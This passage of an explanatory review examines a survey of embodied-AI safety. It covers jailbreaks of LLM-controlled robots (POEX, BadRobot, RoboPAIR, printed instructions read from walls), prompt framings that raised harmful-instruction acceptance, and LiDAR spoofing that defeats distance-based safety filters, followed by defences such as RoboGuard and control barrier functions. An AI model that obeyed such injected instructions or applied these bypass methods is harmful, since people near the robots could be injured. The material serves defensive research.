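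POEX searches for added text that avoids this damage. Its average acceptance rate was 70%, lower than GCG's success rate, but 60% of attempts gave an executable plan. Lu and colleagues also tried it on a real Franka arm and a Unitree humanoid. However, the 60% is their "execution success rate", which scores the written plan rather than whether a robot completed the harmful act.

Scoring rules designed for chatbots can also miss dangerous results. When TAP, another chatbot attack, was tried against Qwen-2.5-7B, the original scoring counted no successes, although a third of the attempts had produced harmful plans that the robot could execute.

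GPT-4 Turbo accepted 97% of Lu and colleagues' harmful instructions under the usual robot prompt, but only 11% under a prompt that simply told it to turn instructions into actions. The usual prompt states that the model generates robot code and includes examples, which seems to make the model treat a violent request as a programming exercise. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a model's safety record as a chatbot.

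*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) argues that attacks such as RoboPAIR and POEX need a lot of computing power and considerable access to the target. This is a fair objection to POEX, which used two data-centre processors to compute its text. It applies less to BadRobot, which needs only a voice, and to the simple rewording that worked in nearly every trial on the Go2.

### Instructions written in the surroundings

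In all of these experiments, the attacker speaks or types to the robot. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) instead places the malicious instruction on a wall or another surface. The robot's vision-language model reads it and treats it as a legitimate task, and the robot can then take harmful actions. The same technique can stop the robot from doing its job. According to the paper, visual text alone can reliably get past the model's safety mechanisms.

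This experiment tested the printed instruction described in the first section. Such instructions may work on more models than invisible changes to an image would. Xing and colleagues cite research in which computed image jailbreaks rarely worked on vision-language models other than the one they were built for, while misleading text in driving scenes fooled several. The computed jailbreaks exploit details of one model, whereas any model that can read text can read a sign. Designers can't simply remove that ability, since a delivery robot needs to read door numbers.

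### Newer models

The survey's table of models ends in 2023, and the three experiments mostly used models from 2023 and 2024. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that can be repeated as new models come out. It has 90 scenes, five for each of 18 kinds of harm. Each scene comes with a harmful request and a similar harmless one, such as moving an arm fast near someone's face versus slowing it near a person. The harmless requests help identify models that look safe only because they refuse everything.

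Yeke and colleagues ran four attacks, including versions of BadRobot and RoboPAIR, against leading vision-language models for robots. Each scene in the benchmark is a single still image, so the benchmark measures the models' answers rather than a robot's movements.

### Models that output movements

An attacker may not need a jailbreak to make a vision-language-action model act dangerously, because the model may not be able to refuse. It outputs movements, not text, so it can refuse only by staying still, and only if it was trained to.

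Some robots use a language model as a planner that directs a separate movement model. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Harness VLA, in which the planner calls a vision-language-action model as a tool by sending it JSON commands. The planner can refuse a spoken request, but an attacker who alters the camera image can affect the movement model after the planner has approved a harmless task.

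The camera attacks in the previous section nearly always stopped a real arm from completing its task, while the adversarial patches caused task failures in simulation. These results show that an attacker can sabotage a robot's task, but not that an attacker could make the arm strike a chosen person, which requires much finer control.

### Unsafe plans without an attacker

A robot can also make a dangerous plan from a well-meant request. Xing and colleagues describe language models that invent plausible but false details, such as a wrong direction or a misidentified object, and act confidently on vague commands. Vision-language models may match a word to the wrong part of an image or lose track of the order of events. If two glasses are on the table and one holds medicine, a household robot told to "clear the glass" should ask which one, but an overconfident model picks one without showing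 any doubt.

The survey doesn't report how often these failures occur, but later experiments give some idea. Lu and colleagues also tested models on 150 harmless tasks, such as putting a pen in a holder. GPT-4 Turbo produced correct plans for all of them, while Qwen-2-7B, a small model of the kind that can run on a robot's own computer, produced correct plans for half. University of Maryland researchers found that simple changes to the inputs, made without calculating an attack, reduced task success by 22.2% in one robotic system and 14.6% in another.

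Robots still struggle in unfamiliar conditions, though less so when they can learn from their mistakes. Li and colleagues report that a coding agent called ASPIRE, without its main tools, succeeded 14% of the time on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that alters familiar handling tasks. With a record of each failure and a library of earlier repairs, it reached 62%, and a further search for better programs added 10 percentage points.

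Such a robot must first detect its failures. On a test called FailBench, the best of 13 vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 when judging whether a robot had completed a handling task, where guessing would score 0.5. A robot that misclassifies a failed attempt to put a glass down safely as a success will carry on to the next step. Flaws in the test can also cause recorded failures. In another experiment that Li and colleagues review, about a quarter of the failed attempts involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted by the scoring rule.

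### Measuring physical harm

The survey's safety datasets can't measure whether a jailbreak makes a robot act dangerously, because they involve no movement. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) comes closer by scoring refusal, planning and execution separately in simulation, using 45 scenarios, 1,350 hazardous tasks and 8,100 instructions. Under jailbreak attacks, its GPT agent still refused 84.94% of requests to harm people, and its execution success rate for such harm was only 0.59%.

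According to *AGENTSAFE*, the 0.59% partly reflects the agent's difficulty in completing the actions, so a more skilful robot that is equally willing to obey could do more harm. Developers who track only the final figure may mistake a robot's lack of skill for safety, and the danger may grow as their robots improve.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) also tests BadRobot, RoboPAIR and POEX, and separately measures how often an attack gets past a safety filter and how often the hazard then occurs. For tasks with a defined end state, it compares the final positions and conditions of objects in the simulator with those the attacker wanted. A fluent plan that gets past the filter but leaves the knife in the drawer counts as a bypass but not as a hazard. This check depends on the simulator, which can miss a slipping grip or a person stepping in the way.

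## Which defences and future research does the survey propose, and how well do they hold up?

In their abstract, Xing and colleagues promise targeted strategies for making embodied AI safer and more reliable, and in the introduction they promise directions for future research. The 2025 version has no chapter on either. Its conclusion lists them in a few lines, as if earlier chapters had already presented them. The first two items, voxel maps and neural radiance fields, appear nowhere else in the survey. An earlier draft may have had a chapter on them. Readers have to work out for themselves what each item would do.

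The survey's first proposal is better grounding, which means tying a language model's words to the robot's actual surroundings. A voxel map divides space into small cubes and records whether each is occupied. A neural radiance field is a neural network that learns a scene from photographs and can then draw it from a new angle. With either one, software could catch a planner that has invented a shelf by checking the spot and finding nothing there. But the robot builds both from its own sensor data, so they wouldn't help much against sensor spoofing. If an attacker moves a wall 15 metres back in the LiDAR data, the map will show the wall there too.

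Better multimodal integration means matching words, images and other sensor readings more reliably, which would help keep a robot from clearing away the wrong glass. It also carries a risk, which Xing and colleagues mention elsewhere, that a false signal in one kind of input can spread to the others.

Robust control keeps a machine stable when the load, the friction or a measurement differs somewhat from what its engineers assumed, and adaptation adjusts the controller as conditions change. Both would help with worn joints and slippery glasses. But engineers design such controllers for errors up to a certain size, and an attacker can introduce a larger one.

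The remaining proposals are checks and backups. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system obeys a stated rule in every situation the model covers. It is suited to finding design flaws in software, but it can't reveal a hazard that nobody wrote into the model. Simulation-to-reality testing uses a physical robot to check whether behaviour from a simulator carries over to unfamiliar conditions. The π0-fast model, which resisted blurred images far better in simulation than on a real arm, shows why this testing is needed. Redundant safety mechanisms, such as a second brake or a separate emergency stop, guard against broken parts, but only if they don't depend on the same sensor or power supply as the parts they back up.

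### Countermeasures in the body of the survey

The chapter on attacks includes countermeasures, usually in a sentence or two after a threat, but Xing and colleagues give no figures for how well any of them works.

| Countermeasure | Threat | How it works | Protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Message interception | Intruders can't read messages or alter them unnoticed | Movements |
| Sensor fusion | Spoofing | Software compares several sensors and looks for contradictions | Movements |
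| Secure boot | Malicious firmware | The robot starts only with firmware it can authenticate | Movements |
| Hardware attestation | Supply chain attacks | Components prove that they are genuine and unaltered | Movements |
| Unlearning | Jailbreaks | Further training makes the model worse at producing harmful text | Words |
| Moderation filter | Harmful answers | A classifier checks answers against 13 categories | Words |
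| Perplexity filter | Computed jailbreaks | Software rejects prompts that look like gibberish | Words |
| Input perturbation | Jailbreaks | The model answers several altered copies of a prompt, and software combines the answers | Words |

Unlearning trains a model to raise its error on harmful examples while lowering its error on harmless ones. According to research that Xing and colleagues summarise, unlearning with text alone makes vision-language models much harder to attack. Adding images brought no further benefit and took far more computing power.

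A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gave the actual words of a prompt the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A prompt scores 20 if each of its words had a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if each had a probability of 1 in 5,000. A threshold between the two would stop the odd strings that GCG produces, but not fluent requests. The survey describes an attack, AutoDAN, that generates readable text to get past such filters.

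Input perturbation makes small changes to the characters in a prompt, which often causes computed jailbreaks to fail. Suppose the model refuses each altered copy of a harmful prompt with a probability of 80%. If the refusals are independent, the model will refuse at least three of five copies 94% of the time. An attack in plain language is less fragile, because a sentence with a few typos still means the same thing.

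Some of the survey's references are wrong, so readers following up these methods may need to find the original papers themselves. For SmoothLLM, the perturbation method, Xing and colleagues cite a paper on a different defence, goal prioritisation. Their reference for ViLA, a robot planner, leads to an article on how technology firms identify markets, and the one for the ReNeLLM jailbreak leads to a study of ethical language in company reports.

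Sensor fusion has some experimental support. Kim and colleagues' GPS spoofing failed at first partly because the drone's motion sensor readings contradicted the false position. But none of the measures in the table checks whether a movement would hurt someone. If the owner of a household robot tells it to swing its arm at a visitor, neither encryption nor secure boot would stop the robot, because the command is intact and the firmware is genuine. A text filter might catch that request, but not the innocent-sounding order that led to the robot dog's "bomb delivery".

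### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Some of the researchers who had jailbroken that robot dog later built RoboGuard, a defence that takes the robot's surroundings into account when it checks a language model's plan, before the robot carries it out (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*).

The robot's designer gives RoboGuard a list of the robot's functions and rules written in ordinary language. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. A separate language model applies each rule to the robot's current map, which lists regions, objects and the connections between them. If the map shows a person in region 3, for example, the rule against harm might become "never go to region 3". This model never receives the user's words, so a jailbreak can't reach it directly.

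It writes the constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never" and "eventually", and RoboGuard joins them into one condition:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a plan must satisfy the constraints from every rule. Conventional software then checks the plan action by action. If the plan satisfies all the constraints, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies them.

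Ravichandran and colleagues tested 70 harmful prompts in each of three kinds of simulated environments, for a total of 210 trials per attack. Both the planner and the guard used GPT-4o. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
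| RoboPAIR, with access to the guard's internal state | not applicable | 5.2% |

RoboGuard let every safe task through. On a real Jackal robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials without the guard and in none with it. Zero successes in 35 trials is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, so the physical test doesn't show that the guard works better on a real robot than in simulation. Ravichandran and colleagues say the simulator let them create harder scenes.

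RoboGuard's output also provably satisfies the constraints, whatever plan it receives. The failures arose from the choice of constraints, which the proof doesn't cover. In some trials, for instance, the guard had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. Step-by-step reasoning helped considerably. In one environment, removing it raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when the model's answers were also more random.

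Another weakness is that RoboGuard relies on the robot's map. In one physical trial, the team told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard imposed no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the approach. If an attacker had hidden the person from the sensors, RoboGuard would never have added that constraint. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures.

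A printed instruction could interfere with the guard by the same route. The guard doesn't receive the user's prompt, but it does receive descriptions of the scene. If the mapping software copied the words on a sign into an object's label, the attacker's text would reach the model that writes the constraints.

### Putting safety into training

RoboGuard needs a plan made of named actions, and many vision-language-action models produce only movements. SafeVLA, which *VLSA* (2025) describes, instead builds safety constraints into such a model's training through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties. A common way to do this is to maximise

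E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d)

where E[R] is the average reward for completing tasks, E[C] is the average cost of unsafe behaviour and d is the permitted cost. The penalty λ rises as long as the average cost is above the limit.

A limit on average cost can still permit a disaster. If the limit is 1, a robot can complete 99 runs at zero cost, cause damage with a cost of 100 in the last one, and still meet the limit, because its average is exactly 1. This is why *VLSA* calls safety a soft objective in such training. The method does not enforce any boundary once the robot is at work.

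*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to separate the two aims. It trains a second model to estimate from camera images whether the robot is still in a region where it can stay safe. Training rewards progress on the task inside that region and teaches recovery near its edge. On five benchmarks, the method reduced accumulated safety cost by 57% on average and improved the task success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA.

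That is a large improvement, and the gain in task success suggests that the robot didn't become safer just by doing less. But some safety violations still occurred. The safety scores used in training come from a vision-language model following a written rubric, so the robot may never learn to avoid a hazard the model overlooks.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

*VLSA* adds a safety layer that works while the robot is moving and requires no retraining. As Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Embodied AI*, it uses control barrier functions. A function of this kind gives every situation a safety margin h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows a movement only if

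dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a constant that determines how quickly the robot may use the margin up. If a proposed movement breaks the rule, such filters typically substitute the closest movement that obeys it.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still, and α is 1 per second. The margin, h, is the distance minus 0.5 metres. At 1.5 metres, h is 1, so dh/dt must be at least −1 and the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.7 metres, h is 0.2 and the limit falls to 0.2 metres per second. At 0.5 metres, the robot may come no closer. Even if the robot always approaches at the highest permitted speed, the margin shrinks from 1 metre to 37 centimetres after one second and 5 centimetres after three, without reaching zero.

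The person's movement counts too. If someone 0.7 metres away walks towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second, the robot has to retreat at 0.3 metres per second to keep the gap from closing too fast. If there is a wall behind the robot, it may have no permitted movement left.

The calculation also depends on an accurate distance measurement. Suppose the person is 0.7 metres away but an attacker adds 0.8 metres to the measurement. The filter receives 1.5 metres and allows the robot to approach at 1 metre per second, five times the safe speed. If the added error stays constant, the robot can reach the person after about 1.2 seconds. The measured distance is then still 0.8 metres, so the filter permits a speed of 0.3 metres per second on impact. With LiDAR, delaying the echo by 5.3 nanoseconds adds 0.8 metres.

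An engineer can allow for sensor error by subtracting the largest expected error from the margin. This is a reasonable precaution for an error of 0.1 metres, but allowing for 0.8 metres would make the robot stop at a measured distance of 1.3 metres, too far away to hand anyone a glass.

In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a related failure the "predictive safety illusion". A world model predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action, and some robots use one as a safety checker. If the prediction is confident but wrong, the checker approves a dangerous action. People may then trust the robot more than they would without a check.

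### What later surveys ask for

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, April 2026) sets out a research agenda that shares several items with the 2025 survey's list, including mathematical guarantees and simulation-to-reality testing, but explains the difficulties more fully. For example, a guarantee for a single camera image isn't enough, because small errors accumulate over a whole movement. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being safe and the steps are independent, a sequence of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of being safe.

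They also want researchers to combine plan checks, monitors and physical fail-safes, which most studies treat separately. One layer may send a command to stop while another sends a command to back away, so the system needs a way to choose between them, and it may have little time. Li, Yin and colleagues put the limit for self-driving cars below 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 1.7 metres.

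The 2025 list omits two of their topics. One is "safety drift", where an update can make previously safe behaviour unsafe, so a robot that passed its tests may need to be tested again. The other is fleets, where many robots run the same model and can therefore make the same mistake at once, just as one flaw exposed several types of Unitree robot.

In their agenda published in May, Li, Zheng and colleagues pay more attention to people and to the robot's body. They point out that researchers can't ethically test the worst accidents on real people, and they ask for better simulations and for ways to study how people confuse or manipulate robots. They suggest world models, among other tools, for simulating rare dangers. The warning from Liu, Chen and colleagues applies again here, because if a world model wrongly predicts a harmless outcome, the robot will also pass the test.

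Li, Zheng and colleagues also call for standard incident reports, which would begin to provide the evidence of real attacks that is thin in the 2025 survey. They also propose soft materials, low-impact motors and mechanical fail-safes, which, unlike the filters, reduce harm after every software check has failed.

Defence research has so far focused largely on the last stages before a robot moves. Liu and colleagues at Wuhan University collected 61 defence records and found them concentrated on actions and on protection while the robot is running. Long-term memory, networks, trust between robots and the accuracy of the recorded state of the world received less attention. This imbalance matters because RoboGuard and distance-based filters both rely on the recorded state being accurate.

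The 2026 version of the survey, with its new classification of risks, proposes a more coherent set of defences than the 2025 list. According to the abstract, Xing and Li combine perceptual redundancy, runtime monitoring and safety mechanisms enforced by hardware. In the spoofing example, an ultrasonic sensor might report 0.7 metres while the LiDAR reports 1.5 metres. A cautious robot would act on the shorter distance. An attacker who wanted to hide a person would then have to deceive both sensors, but one who wanted to stop the robot with a phantom obstacle would need to deceive only one.

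The benefit of several layers depends on how independent they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three layers misses one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through. If the runtime monitor relies on the sensors' false distance, it adds no protection against that attack, and one in a hundred gets through. A mechanical speed limit doesn't use the distance. A limit of 0.1 metres per second wouldn't prevent the collision in the example, but it would reduce the energy of the impact to a ninth. It would also make the robot slow even in an empty room.
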